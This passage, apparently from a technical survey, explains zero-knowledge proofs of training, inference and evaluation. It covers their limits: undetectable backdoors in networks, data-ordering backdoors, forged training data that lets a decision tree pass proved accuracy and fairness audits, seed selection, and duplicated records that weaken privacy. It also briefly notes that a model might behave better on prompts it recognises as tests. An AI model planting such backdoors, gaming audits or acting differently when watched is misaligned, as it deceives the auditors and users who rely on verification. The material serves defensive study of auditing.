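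Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the customer can block this route by supplying the random numbers, by requiring a proof that the company drew them properly, or by having several servers generate them jointly. So in a proof of training, a trustworthy source must fix both the starting weights and the order of the examples. But this only helps a customer who specifies the algorithm and the data and needs only computing power from the company. Goldwasser and colleagues consider the problem much harder when the company provides both computing power and expertise, as AI developers usually do, and they leave that case open.

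A correct robustness certificate excludes a backdoor near the input it covers, because a nearby input with a different answer would make the bound false. But if the lattice problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient method can issue certificates for clean cosine networks that reach as far as the backdoor's alterations. Such a method would fail on the backdoored networks, so anyone could use it to tell the two apart, which the theorem rules out. The same reasoning applies to any score that a verifier can compute efficiently from the weights and the training data. Directional sharpness is such a score, so although it detected the planted trigger in the image experiment, it could not reliably detect this backdoor.

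These networks are much simpler than a modern language model. Their hidden weights are set at random and never changed, whereas ordinary training adjusts all the weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues do not know whether their white-box backdoors would survive that. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) mentions a later extension to some language models, but it relies on a method of scrambling programs that is still far too inefficient for practical use. The theorem shows that passing every efficient test, even with full access to the weights, does not in general prove that a model has no backdoor, but it does not show that anyone can hide a backdoor of this kind in a commercial chatbot.

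### Defenses and replies

Bogdanov and colleagues also describe a weakness in the lattice-based backdoor, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn had pointed out to them. An outsider without the key can efficiently find alterations that fool the model at least as well as those found with the key. The backdoor is still undetectable, but it gives its owner no real advantage. Bogdanov and colleagues then construct a backdoor for a restricted class of deep networks that does give its owner an advantage, and that even a detector with unlimited computing power would have little chance of noticing. The owner can use it to find very different inputs that the model treats as nearly identical.

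*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) finds that attackers who can only tamper with the training examples are easier to defend against. Such an attacker attaches the malicious reply to every example that satisfies a secret rule, and the model learns the rule from the examples. A defender who has equally many labeled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the model, and the attack fails. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attack and the defender's reconstruction of the rule both succeeded when the rule was simple, and neither did better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

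Kaneko's theorem requires the defender to have examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, which may be difficult to get before an attack. The theorem is also about reconstructing the rule, which is a different task from detecting a backdoor. It does not apply to the 2022 constructions, which insert the secret through the random numbers or directly through the weights. A developer that trains its own model controls both the random numbers and the weights.

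Another option is to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. Its simplest example is a program that adds and subtracts correctly for most but not all inputs. Suppose the arithmetic is modulo 10, and a user suspects that the program gives a wrong answer for 3 + 4. She picks a random number, say 8, and asks for 3 + 8, which is 1, and 4 − 8, which is 6. Then she asks for 1 + 6 and gets 7. She repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common answer. Corrupting only 3 + 4 doesn't change her result, because she asks that question for only two of the ten possible random numbers, 0 and 4, and the correct answers from the other rounds outnumber the wrong ones.

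The method's only assumptions about the model are ones that the user can check, such as its average accuracy. It also needs the correct answers to have a simple structure, such as being close to a linear function or a polynomial. A provider could in principle include the cleaning procedure in a proof of inference, but would then have to prove several runs for each answer. That might suit a model that predicts a price from a few measurements. Nobody knows of a comparable structure in good chatbot replies.

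### Can anyone write a safety specification?

Proponents of "guaranteed safe AI" think researchers can supply the missing relation. They want developers to provide a safety specification for an AI system, a mathematical model of the world in which the system acts, and a proof that the system meets the specification in that model. The specification doesn't have to define safety in general. For an insulin pump's controller, it might be that the pump never delivers more than a set dose in an hour.

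A developer could combine such a guarantee with the proofs described here by committing to the controller's weights, proving in zero knowledge that they satisfy the dose limit for every possible sensor reading, and later proving that each command came from those weights. Backdoors would matter much less, because a limit that holds for every input also holds for inputs that contain a trigger. The results on undetectable backdoors mean that developers can't expect to find a proof of the limit for every network. They may have to design the system from the start so that a proof exists, for instance by adding a simple component that cuts off any command above the limit.

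Andrew Dickson objects to this use of formal verification. He argues that a proof applies to a system of symbols, which the physical world is not. Scientists have no complete set of rules for biology, and they cannot measure starting conditions precisely enough to derive firm predictions about the threats that worry people most. The pump's controller, for example, could stay within its dose limit and still harm a patient who skipped a meal if the world model left out meals.

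Both sides can cite chip design, where engineers have put enormous effort into verification. In one published case, proving that a circuit divides double-precision numbers correctly took 7.5 hours of computing. Engineers usually verify parts of a chip this way and test the whole by simulation. Skeptics infer that testing will also matter most for an AI system acting in the world, which is far more complicated than a processor.

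Supporters reply that the 7.5 hours are needed only once and that engineers can reuse the proof of one part in the proof of a larger system. Anyone can then check the result without trusting the manufacturer. Supporters also expect AI to do much of the proving. Anthropic's machine-checked proofs for 123 open-source libraries suggest that AI can already do this, at least for ordinary software, though some skeptics doubted that it would be able to in time.

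Faster proving does not answer Dickson's main objection, because it does not show whether something important is missing from a specification or a world model. That risk is manageable for a dose limit, which doctors can read and criticize. For a general chatbot, someone would first have to specify when it is safe to answer the question about cleaning products.

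## Does a proof show that the committed training data is honest?

A proof of training shows that a stated procedure turns the committed data into the committed weights. It does not show that the data is honest, because the procedure runs just as well on invented data. The commitment only prevents the developer from changing the data afterward.

Proving a computation on data does not show that the data is true, complete and fairly chosen. This gap is the input honesty problem, and formal definitions do not solve it. In *ZKBoost* (2026), which covers models built from decision trees, soundness means that the prover must know some dataset from which the training algorithm produces the committed model, so an invented dataset satisfies the definition. Tan and colleagues write in their paper on directional sharpness that research on proofs of training generally assumes authenticated data.

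Some "proofs of training" don't refer to a training dataset. The public statement in *zkLLMPoT* (2026) contains the model's architecture, the training objective, a commitment to the weights, some evaluation texts and a claimed value. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes as an advantage that the computation such proofs require does not depend on the number of training steps. But by the definitions in the earlier table they are proofs of evaluation, and the name "proof of training" could mislead someone who wants to know about the data.

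### Four ways committed data can mislead

Suppose a drug company trains a model to predict which patients its drug will harm. It commits to 100,000 hospital records and proves that it trained the model on them.

The company could have falsified some records before committing to them. If it changed "liver damage" to "no side effects" in 1,000 of them, the model will underestimate the risk of liver damage.

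Or it could have deleted those 1,000 patients' records. The committed records would then all be genuine, so an auditor who compared them with hospital files would find nothing wrong.

The company could also have used a forbidden source indirectly. Suppose some patients refused to share their records. The company trains a private model on those records anyway, has that model write fictional cases, and commits only to the fictional cases. The committed data contains none of the forbidden records, but a model trained on it can still learn much of what it would have learned from them.

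Finally, the company may misdescribe genuine data. For example, it could commit to records from one hospital and announce that they come from twenty. The commitment is a short string of digits, so no one can tell from it that the announcement is false.

The proof of training is valid in all four cases. The company could add conditions on the data to the relation, such as requiring every blood pressure to be within the possible range. This would catch carelessly invented data but not plausible inventions.

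### ZkAudit and its audits

ZkAudit, which Waiwitlikhit and colleagues published in 2024, was an early system for answering outsiders' questions about a secret dataset. It works on image classifiers and small recommender systems. It begins with the proof of training described earlier, which commits the developer to its data and final weights. Training starts from random weights or a public pre-trained model.

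Anyone can then propose an audit, which is a function F of the data and the weights. The developer computes F privately and publishes the answer, along with a proof that it used the committed data and weights. The developer can decline an audit, for example if F would output the dataset.

A dishonest dataset does the least harm to audits that mainly concern the weights. The censorship audit checks whether a recommender system ranks a certain item suspiciously low. Estimating a film's rank to within five percentage points took 600 samples and cost $0.42, and estimating it to within one point cost $10.59. The result describes how the committed model behaves, so it would hold even if the company had invented all the training data. But Waiwitlikhit and colleagues note that, for a social network, the auditor must also have reason to believe that the model's input data is valid and that the company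 prepared it correctly.

The copyright audit depends much more on the dataset. It compares a numerical summary of every training image with a summary of the rights holder's image. If the developer is dishonest, a clean result shows only that the committed set contains nothing similar enough to trigger the test. The developer may have altered the rights holder's image until it passed, or trained on images generated by another model that was trained on it. Even an honest developer may have started from a public pre-trained model that was trained on the image.

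An audit of demographic balance is even easier to defeat, because the developer can relabel people or invent new ones. ZkAudit's most expensive example, at $8,456, trains a recommender system twice to see how changing the inputs affects its recommendations. If the developer had invented the ratings, the comparison would be correct but would reveal little about real users. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZkAudit does not protect against data poisoning, in which someone manipulates the training data to corrupt the model.

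### Different data, same weights

A verifier generally can't work out from the weights which data the developer used, because different data can lead to the same weights. In the earlier training example, the weight started at 1, and the example "4 should give 12" moved it to 3. The example "8 should give 12" also moves it to 3. The model first answers 8, which is 4 too low, so the new weight is 1 + (4·8)/16 = 3. A developer could therefore produce a valid proof that the weight came from either example.

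Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, studied what this means for people who ask a developer to remove their data from a model. Suppose the developer keeps a log of the weights at every step and the batch of examples behind each update. A verifier repeats some steps and accepts small differences, since floating-point arithmetic is noisy. The developer can replace each logged batch that contains the unwanted record with one that produces nearly the same update, which researchers call forging. The log no longer contains the record, although the developer has not changed the model.

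Forging works because each update uses the average over a batch, and the averages of large random samples are close together. Let σ² measure how much the updates from single examples vary. The probability that a batch of b examples gives an update more than ε away from the overall average is then at most

σ²/(bε²)

so doubling the batch size halves the bound. Thudi and colleagues tested this on a small classifier of handwritten digits by drawing many random batches and keeping the best match. With batches of 1,000 examples, the forged update typically landed within about a millionth of the original, measured as the distance between the two sets of weights.

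Whether that is close enough depends on the noise, which Suliman, Halimi and colleagues measured by repeating training steps in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024). When a forger replaced a whole batch in ordinary 32-bit training, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest noise measured, so a well-informed verifier would catch the forgery. Replacing one example in a batch of 100 was harder to detect in a less precise number format, where the error was sometimes as small as the noise. The tolerance is also difficult to set, because the noise for the digit classifier was about ten times larger when the verifier used a different type of GPU from the developer. A strict verifier could therefore reject an honest log.

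An exact proof of training avoids the problem of tolerance. It uses whole-number arithmetic, so a substitute batch must produce exactly the committed weights. Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding such a batch is infeasible even for simple models, if the examples must also have valid pixel values and labels. The conjecture is unproven, and coarse rounding could in principle help a forger by making slightly different results equal.

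But a developer can get around an exact proof by actually training on the substitute batches. Thudi and colleagues point out that verifiable computing shows which data went into a computation but doesn't stop someone from choosing that data to imitate an earlier run. The new weights will be almost the same as the old ones, and the proof will correctly show that the committed dataset lacks the unwanted record.

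*zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes this harder by using a verifiable random function to choose the batches, so the developer cannot pick convenient ones. Duplicates are still a problem, because if two hospitals hold the same scan and one withdraws its copy, the other copy has the same effect on the model. The paper therefore adds a proof that measures how closely each remaining record matches the deleted one, but someone must still decide what to do about the close matches.

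### Seeds, data order and starting weights

Even if the data is honest, the developer can manipulate the other inputs to training. A random seed often determines both the starting weights and the order of the examples. A developer that picks the seed can train many models with different seeds, keep the one it likes best, and produce a valid proof of training for it.

Tan, Gascón and colleagues, in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, trained a reference model and 1,000 others that differed only in the seed. By choosing among them, a developer could reverse up to 13.4% of the reference model's confident predictions. The team counted a prediction as confident if the model gave one class a probability of at least 55%, so many of these cases were probably close to begin with. A bank that wanted to refuse a particular borderline applicant could still search for a seed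 that produced a refusal.

Choosing the order of the data can do more damage. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021) describes how an attacker can plant a backdoor using only clean, correctly labeled examples, so an auditor could inspect every record in the dataset and find nothing wrong. The attacker works out how images with a hidden trigger would change the weights, then finds batches of ordinary images that change them in a similar way. The experiments inserted 80 such batches, but most models needed only three to five.

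Starting weights can carry even more hidden information. Goldwasser and colleagues insert their undetectable backdoor through these weights, which can also conceal earlier training. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to supply training data, warns that a developer could train on privately scraped web data before training on the trust's data. If the proof covers only the later stage, the influence of the private data is hidden in the starting weights. The relation should therefore require that the starting weights come from the agreed seed or from a public model whose history the verifier accepts.

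A single verifier could supply the seed, but Tan and colleagues note that a developer with many verifiers would have to train a separate model for each. Public randomness solves this if the developer commits to the data first and everyone has agreed which later random value to use. One source is a beacon run by NIST, the US standards agency, which publishes 512 random bits every minute. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) explains that combining these bits with bits from other sources gives a random result as long as at least one source is truly random. This requires that no source sees the others' bits before choosing its own.

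Computing the seed from a hash of the data commitment would avoid the need for a beacon, and ZkAudit offers a version of this. But a commitment contains a random number that the developer picks, so the developer can try 1,000 numbers, get 1,000 seeds, and publish the commitment that leads to the best model. Hashing the data itself prevents this but makes the proof take more computation, and the developer could still get a new seed by changing one pixel in one image.

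Even with a beacon, a developer can abandon a disappointing run, make a new commitment and wait for new random bits. Observers can notice this only if developers have to register every commitment publicly, including those for runs they later drop. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) also treats a verifiable advance commitment to the seed as part of proving which data produced a model.

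For some simple models, Tan and colleagues avoid the seed altogether. Their method applies when the loss has the shape of a bowl with a single lowest point. If the bowl curves upward at a rate of at least λ everywhere, then

distance from the best weights ≤ slope at the current weights / λ

With a slope of 0.01 and a λ of 0.5, the weights are within 0.02 of the best ones, whatever seed the developer used. The developer proves only that the slope is small. This suits models such as logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions, but training a large language model is not known to be a bowl-shaped problem. The method also measures the distance to the best weights for the committed data. False data changes which weights are best, so a small slope doesn't show that the data is honest.

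### Who vouches for the data?

Someone outside the proof has to vouch for the data. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for this by proving that no zero-knowledge method can handle every claim that depends on an outside source. Suppose a company says that its secret molecule passed a laboratory test. To guard against an invented result, a verifier has to ask the laboratory to repeat the test, which means submitting the molecule and revealing the secret.

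The laboratory can solve this problem by signing each result together with the molecule it tested. The company can then prove in zero knowledge that it holds a molecule with a signed passing result. The verifier has to trust the laboratory to sign only genuine results and to keep its key private.

Hospitals could sign patient records in the same way, and the relation for training could require a valid signature on every record. That would exclude the drug company's altered records and fictional cases, and the signatures would show how many hospitals had contributed. The verifier would have to trust the hospitals, whose doctors may have recorded wrong diagnoses. The company could still leave out signed records it disliked. To prevent this, each hospital could sign a numbered list of all its relevant records, and the relation could require the training data to include every record on the list.

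For measurements, the signer can be an instrument with a secure chip, called an attested sensor. The verifier then doesn't have to trust a person to enter readings honestly, but does have to trust the chip's maker and whoever installed and calibrated the device. The signature also does not prove that the device measured the right thing. For example, a camera can sign a photograph of a screen that shows a fake scene, and a thermometer can sign a reading taken in the wrong room.

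Liu and Sharma (2026) apply attestation to the training run itself in *Training Witnesses*. Their software records a fingerprint of the weights and data at each update and replays a random sample of updates, about 1% in their tests. Verifiers can then ask whether a particular piece of data was in the run. For a model with two billion weights, the method slowed training by at most 19%, far less than a zero-knowledge proof of every step would. But the faster version relies on a scrambled program that runs on the trainer's own machine, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot forge or extract it. The verifier must also know the full starting state. Even when a document is correctly reported absent, the run may have included a paraphrase of it.

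With a data custodian, one institution vouches for the data instead of many separate sources. In *ZKPROV* (2025), an authority signs approved datasets, and the model provider proves that its model comes from one of them. The design assumes that the provider may cheat but that the authority is honest. A regulator can inspect one custodian more easily than thousands of websites or clinics. But if the custodian collects a biased sample or labels it badly, every developer who uses the data inherits the fault and can still produce valid proofs.

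The easiest precaution is for the company to commit to its training data early. If a photographer complains in June that a model was trained on her picture, a commitment from July is weak evidence, because the company has had time to assemble a dataset without the picture and train a similar model on it. A commitment from the previous year is stronger evidence, because the company did not yet know which picture it would want to hide. Even then, the verifier has to trust whoever certified the date, and the data may have been false from the start.

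An auditor can test for falsified records by sampling. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes a scheme in which the data's owner registers a commitment at a certified time and a later beacon value selects the records to reveal. Election auditors similarly fix a list of ballots before drawing a random sample. If a drug company falsified 1,000 of its 100,000 records, a sample of 500 would miss all of them less than 1% of the time. If it falsified only 50, the sample would miss them all about 78% of the time. The auditor also needs something to compare the sample with, such as the hospitals' own files.

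Sampling the committed data can't reveal deleted records, however large the sample. To find them, the auditor has to draw names from the hospitals' patient lists and ask the company to prove that each patient's record is in the committed data.

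## Can a model pass a proved evaluation and still fail in use?

A model can pass a proved evaluation and still fail in use, most easily when the provider knew the test examples before it committed to the model. The proof shows that the committed weights earned a stated score on one audit set. It doesn't show how the model handles other examples.

An auditor can test a finished model however the provider made it, so testing seems to avoid the problem of dishonest training data. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes how a provider could prove the result of such a test. The provider runs its secret model on every example in a dataset and makes a zkSNARK for each answer. Each proof contains a hash of the weights, which serves as the shared commitment. A customer who later doubts a reply can demand a proof that the same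 weights produced it. This would catch a company that fine-tunes a model for safety, publishes the safety results, and then serves the version without the fine-tuning.

The provider can publish every answer or use a further proof to reveal only the total score. Publishing the answers lets outsiders look for problems that don't show up in the total, such as face recognition that works much better on white and male faces.

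Speed was the main obstacle in 2024. The largest language model in the team's tests had only 250,000 weights, and proving each token took 46 minutes. At FlashProve's speed, a single GPU could prove a 400-billion-weight model's computation on 10,000 short test requests in about 26 hours.

The choice of test data is harder to fix. South and colleagues make that choice public, because a score on an unknown test means little. But the test may then be a well-known benchmark that the provider has already seen. They acknowledge that a provider could train a model to do well on the benchmark, serve that same model to everyone, and pass every check.

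### The attack game

Luck and colleagues, in a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, show how badly a model can perform in use after passing a proved evaluation. Their main example is an insurance company that uses a model to approve or deny claims. An auditor requires the model to be more than 95% accurate, but the company saves money by denying claims.

They describe the conflict as a game. Someone draws an audit set at random from real claims and shows it to the company, which then produces a model and its training data. The company wins if the model passes on the audit set but falls short of the required accuracy on claims in general and denies more than 90% of them. They assume the proofs are perfect, so the company cannot win by breaking the cryptography.

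A company can pass a proved evaluation with a model that fails in use. For example, the model could be a list of the audit claims with their correct answers, plus the rule "deny everything else". Soundness prevents the company from proving false statements, but the statement that this model answers every audit claim correctly is true. The commitment does not help either, because the company commits to this model and then uses the same one for its customers.

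### Forging the training data

A proof of training does not rule out such a list. It establishes that the model came from an agreed learning algorithm, but the company can choose training data from which the algorithm learns the list. Luck and colleagues call this data forging. It differs from the forged training logs described earlier because the company actually trains on the forged data.

The main attack uses decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions such as "Is the claim above $500?" Suppose the model sees only the amount of each claim, and the audit set contains claims for $300 and $800 that it should approve. The company puts both in its training data with the correct answers, then adds invented claims for $299, $301, $799 and $801, all marked "deny". The standard algorithm keeps adding questions until the tree fits every example, so the finished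 tree approves only claims within about 50 cents of $300 or $800.

Real claims have many features, and the company needs two invented neighbors for each feature of each audit claim. Luck and colleagues prove that the resulting tree approves nothing outside a small neighborhood of the audit claims. The company followed the agreed algorithm exactly, so it can add a valid proof of training to its valid proof of accuracy.

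A similar attack works on fairness audits. Demographic parity, a common fairness measure, compares the approval rates of two groups. The company gives the audit claims random answers, so men and women have similar approval rates in the audit, and labels the invented neighbors by sex. An accuracy test on the same claims would expose this version, since random answers are often wrong. But the company could instead have the tree memorize any answers that pass both tests.

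### How large the gap can be

Luck and colleagues tested the attacks on six public tabular datasets on subjects such as employment, income, credit and crime. They set aside 30% of each dataset as fresh data and used 1,000 examples as the audit set, or 500 for the smaller German Credit dataset. They built the training data from the rest. They varied the amount of forgery from none to the maximum, where every audit example had invented neighbors and every label in the ordinary training data was reversed, and averaged the results over ten runs.

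In one attack, a decision tree was over 99% accurate on the audit set and under 30% accurate on fresh data. That is worse than guessing at random between two answers, because the attack was designed to make the model as inaccurate as possible.

The team also used one of the employment datasets to test the case of a company that wants to deny claims. The tree's denial rate stayed close to an honest model's on the audit set but approached 100% on fresh data. It was still right on about 60% of the fresh cases, because "deny" was the correct answer for about that many.

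In tests on three datasets, the fairness attack produced a gap in approval rates between the sexes of nearly 0 on the audit set and nearly 1 on fresh data. A gap of 1 means the model approves everyone of one sex and nobody of the other.

Decision trees are easy to attack because they can treat a tiny region differently from everything around it. The attack also worked on XGBoost, a method that combines many trees, once the team added extra copies of the audit data. The evidence for neural networks is preliminary, and the effect was smaller. On employment data, networks designed to encourage memorization averaged 88.82% accuracy on the audit set and 69.83% on other data, so they would have failed an audit that required 95% accuracy. The team did not test language models.

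A provider can also raise its score by knowing only part of the audit set. Suppose a model is 80% accurate on fresh data, and the provider has trained it to memorize half of the audit examples. It will answer all of that half correctly and about 80% of the other half, so the provider can prove a score of about 90%.

### Statistical tests on the training data

An auditor could ask the provider to prove that its training data resembles the audit set. One standard method is Welch's t-test, which checks whether two groups have the same average, such as average age. The provider can pass this test by adding many copies of the audit set to the training data. If the data contains 980 copies of each audit record and 20 invented neighbors, the invented records make up only 2% of the data and barely affect the averages. The tree still learns to deny other claims, because the algorithm fits the invented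 records too.

In the experiments, forged data often looked more like the audit set than honest data did. The t-test compares averages, and a statistic near zero means they are very similar. For one group in the employment data, the statistic for age was 0.65 with honest training data and 0.003 with forged data. Neither the t-test nor Levene's test, which compares how widely values are spread, detected the forgeries at the usual 5% threshold. An auditor might find such a close match suspicious, but the provider could make the match less close at a somewhat higher risk of failing the audit.

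Luck and colleagues prove that the same trick defeats any test that depends only on the proportion of records in each range of values, provided that no single record affects the result much. The proof does not cover every test. Counting exact duplicates, for example, would catch the simplest version of the trick, although the provider could respond by changing each copy slightly. The team thinks other statistical tests are unlikely to work but has not proved it.

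### Nine published schemes

Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes for auditing models privately and judged six to be at least partly vulnerable to this attack. In three of the six, the provider chooses or knows the data that the audit depends on. The other three are not described in enough detail for a firm verdict, but their designers suggest testing on public datasets, which would make the schemes vulnerable.

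The remaining three resist it for different reasons. FairProof certifies single decisions, so there is no audit set to memorize. OATH also checks fairness on real customers' questions. In a 2022 scheme by Daniel Kang and colleagues, the provider commits to its model before the client reveals the test data. All three still prove something only about the examples tested or the questions already asked.

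Luck and colleagues found no mistakes in the cryptography of the vulnerable schemes. The schemes prove what their formal definitions require, but those definitions do not cover fresh data, which auditors care about.

### Private training with duplicated records

One of the vulnerable schemes certifies privacy. Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential-DPproof*, describe how a company can prove that it trained a model with differential privacy, which limits how much the model reveals about any one record. If datasets D and D′ differ in a single record, then for every possible set of outcomes

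P(outcome with D) ≤ e^ε · P(outcome with D′) + a tiny allowance

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. The usual algorithm takes a random batch of records at each step and calculates how each record would change the weights. It then shrinks any change above a set size and adds random noise to the total. The proof covers all these operations. To prevent the company from picking convenient noise, the random seed combines a number the company has committed to with one the auditor chooses afterward.

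The team certified an image classifier with 91% accuracy and an ε of 0.55. At that ε, replacing one record could make any outcome at most about 1.73 times as likely (e^0.55 ≈ 1.73), apart from the allowance. The certification took about 100 hours. To keep the proof manageable, the team trained only a simple final layer on features that another method had extracted from the images.

This guarantee applies to each record, not each person. If the company includes a patient's record ten times, changing her information changes ten records, and the factor that the guarantee allows rises from 1.73 to 1.73¹⁰, or about 245. The company can weaken her privacy this way without seeing any audit data, and it can still prove that it ran the algorithm correctly.

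Shamsabadi and colleagues state that their certificate limits leakage from the committed data, and suggest extending it to rule out manipulation before the commitment. They argue that the shared seed reduces a company's incentive to manipulate the data, because the company cannot predict the training run. The shared seed is a weak defense against duplicates, because they reduce privacy whatever the seed is.

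An auditor cannot establish privacy by testing the finished model. Attacks on the model can show that it leaks at least a certain amount, but a better attack might reveal more. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* proves that querying a model cannot verify any guarantee of differential privacy, assuming that secure digital signatures exist. For any private training algorithm, there is another whose models reveal the dataset to anyone who knows a backdoor but look like the private algorithm's models to everyone else who queries them.

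Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign her own record with a separate key, and the company could prove that no key appears twice. They leave open how to do this efficiently and whether it would stop other kinds of forgery.

### Commit, sample, prove

To fix this for accuracy and fairness, Luck and colleagues propose that the provider commit to its model before the auditor draws a random audit set. The provider then proves the committed model's score on that set. The insurance company can no longer list the right answers, because it would have to guess which claims the auditor will draw.

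Statistics can now connect the audit score to the model's performance on fresh data. Let ℓ be the model's true error rate, meaning the share of all claims that it gets wrong. The auditor draws n claims independently, and X is 1 for each wrong answer and 0 for each right one. Because the provider fixed the model before the draw, X has an average of ℓ for every claim. Let ℓ̂ be the error rate in the audit. For any positive number λ, Markov's inequality gives

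P(ℓ̂ − ℓ ≥ δ) ≤ e^(−λnδ) · (E[e^(λ(X − ℓ))])ⁿ

where E means the average over all claims. A lemma by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding shows that this average is at most e^(λ²/8), since X always lies between 0 and 1. The right side is therefore at most e^(n(λ²/8 − λδ)). This is smallest when λ = 4δ, which gives e^(−2nδ²). The same bound applies if the audit error is too low instead of too high, so adding the two cases gives

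P(|ℓ̂ − ℓ| ≥ δ) ≤ 2·exp(−2nδ²)

With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.02, the exponent is −2 · 10,000 · 0.0004 = −8. The bound is 2·e⁻⁸, or about 0.0007.

Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most 5% and allows for sampling error by passing any model with at most 7% errors in the audit. The chance of failing a model that meets the 5% target is then at most 0.0007, as is the chance of passing a model with a true error rate above 9%. So an audit that aims for 95% accuracy guarantees about 91%. With 1,000 claims, the same confidence would require raising the allowance δ from 0.02 to 0.063, and the guarantee would fall to about 82%.

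Fairness audits need more data, because the bound for demographic parity is 4·exp(−2mδ²), where m is the size of the smaller group in the audit set. If only 500 of the 10,000 claims come from that group and δ is 0.02, the bound is above 1 and provides no guarantee.

Luck and colleagues prove that the chance of a false certificate is at most about the sum of this sampling error and the proof system's own error. The sampling error is by far the larger of the two, and it adds up over repeated attempts. If an auditor let a provider submit 1,000 bad models, each with a 0.0007 chance of passing, at least one would pass about half the time. The auditor can reduce this risk by limiting attempts or drawing more claims. With 20,000 claims, the bound for each attempt falls below one in four million.

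### What the repair still needs

The audit set must stay secret until the provider has committed. The proof does not show whether it stayed secret, because the statement being proved contains the commitment and the audit set but not the order in which they appeared. The proof would be equally valid if the auditor had leaked the set in advance. Customers who were not present therefore need a dated commitment and either a trusted auditor or a public beacon, as with the sampling of training data.

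The provider usually sees the audit set while making the proof, so the auditor cannot safely reuse it for a later model. One solution is to keep collecting new data. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) describes benchmarks built from six-month collections of recent research papers in eight fields. Software turns passages into questions about the order of the text, missing words, or what comes next. A developer that commits to a model in June cannot have trained it on papers that first appeared in July.

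Another solution is to hide the audit set even during the test. Luck and colleagues mention secure multiparty computation, which lets the auditor and the provider calculate a score together without showing each other their data. *Attestable Audits* (2025) uses trusted hardware to protect both the test data and the model, but this requires trusting the chip's maker. A third option is to keep checking the model on real customers' questions, though this finds problems only after the model is in use.

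The audit set must also represent the cases the model will handle in use, because the bound applies only to the source from which the auditor drew the examples. If the claims all date from a dry year, a good score is weak evidence of how the model will handle claims after a flood. For a chatbot, nobody has a complete list of future questions to draw from. Safety evaluators often write difficult prompts by hand, and the bound does not apply to these because they are not a random sample. A model might also recognize artificial-looking prompts as a test and behave better than usual, even if the developer committed to the model first.

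The bound also assumes scores between 0 and 1. *zkLLMPoT* lets an auditor choose the evaluation of a committed language model, but its standard measure is a loss based on the probability the model gave to each correct token. One very unlikely token can produce a huge loss, so the auditor would have to cap the loss and rescale it to apply the bound.

Even a perfect random sample can miss rare failures. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one question in 100,000, an audit of 10,000 random questions has about a 90% chance of including none that trigger a dangerous answer.

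## Can a proof of training bound the total compute used?

A proof of training cannot bound the total compute a developer used. It can show how many operations the declared run took, but it provides no information about computations outside that run.

Governments use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to decide which models need closer oversight. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations matches the most advanced models and may pose systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass this threshold, and must then assess its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover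 or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Enforcement still relies on developers' own reports, a weakness stressed in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026).

### Why no proof can rule out another run

A proof of training shows that there are data and a seed from which the stated procedure produces the committed weights. Verifying a cap on total compute also requires showing that no relevant computation was left out of the account, which the proof does not do.

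A proof of training cannot show that the developer did no other training run. Suppose two developers run the same procedure with the same data and seed and get the same weights, but the second also trains another model elsewhere. If both use the same random numbers for their commitments and proofs, they produce identical files, so a verifier who accepts the first developer's proof must also accept the second's.

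To tell the two developers apart, the verifier needs an observation that differs between them, such as a count of chips. Stronger cryptography would not help, because soundness only prevents proofs of false statements, and both developers' statements are true. Adding "the developer ran nothing else" to the relation would not help either, because a relation can test only the public values and the witness, and the second developer would leave the other model out of the witness.

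A proof of training gives something close to a lower bound. Nobody knows a general way to get the result of a long training run without doing roughly that much work, so someone probably performed at least the operations in the proof. A developer could therefore prove that its model is above the EU threshold, but to stay outside the rules it would have to show that the model is below the threshold, which requires an upper bound.

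Proving every step prevents a developer from misreporting the declared run. The developer could not hide extra layers or steps, because the committed weights would no longer follow from the declared procedure. But the compute count covers only the work of turning the given starting weights and data into the finished weights. It leaves out any compute the developer used before, after or alongside the run.

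### A worked account

A common estimate of training compute is six operations per weight per token. Reading a token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weight takes about four more. A developer that trains a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens therefore declares

6 × 7·10¹⁰ × 1.5·10¹³ = 6.3·10²⁴ operations

This is below the EU threshold, and the developer has a valid proof of the whole run.

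However, 5 trillion of the tokens are synthetic data that a larger "teacher" model generated, using 10¹² weights for each token. Generating text takes only the two reading operations per weight, so producing the synthetic data took 2 × 10¹² × 5 × 10¹² = 10²⁵ operations, more than the declared run. The developer also abandoned three earlier runs of 2 × 10²⁴ operations each while looking for good settings.

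| Item | Operations | Covered by the proof? | Counts toward the EU threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared run | 6.3·10²⁴ | Yes | Yes |
| Synthetic data | 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| Three discarded runs | 6·10²⁴ | No | Probably not |
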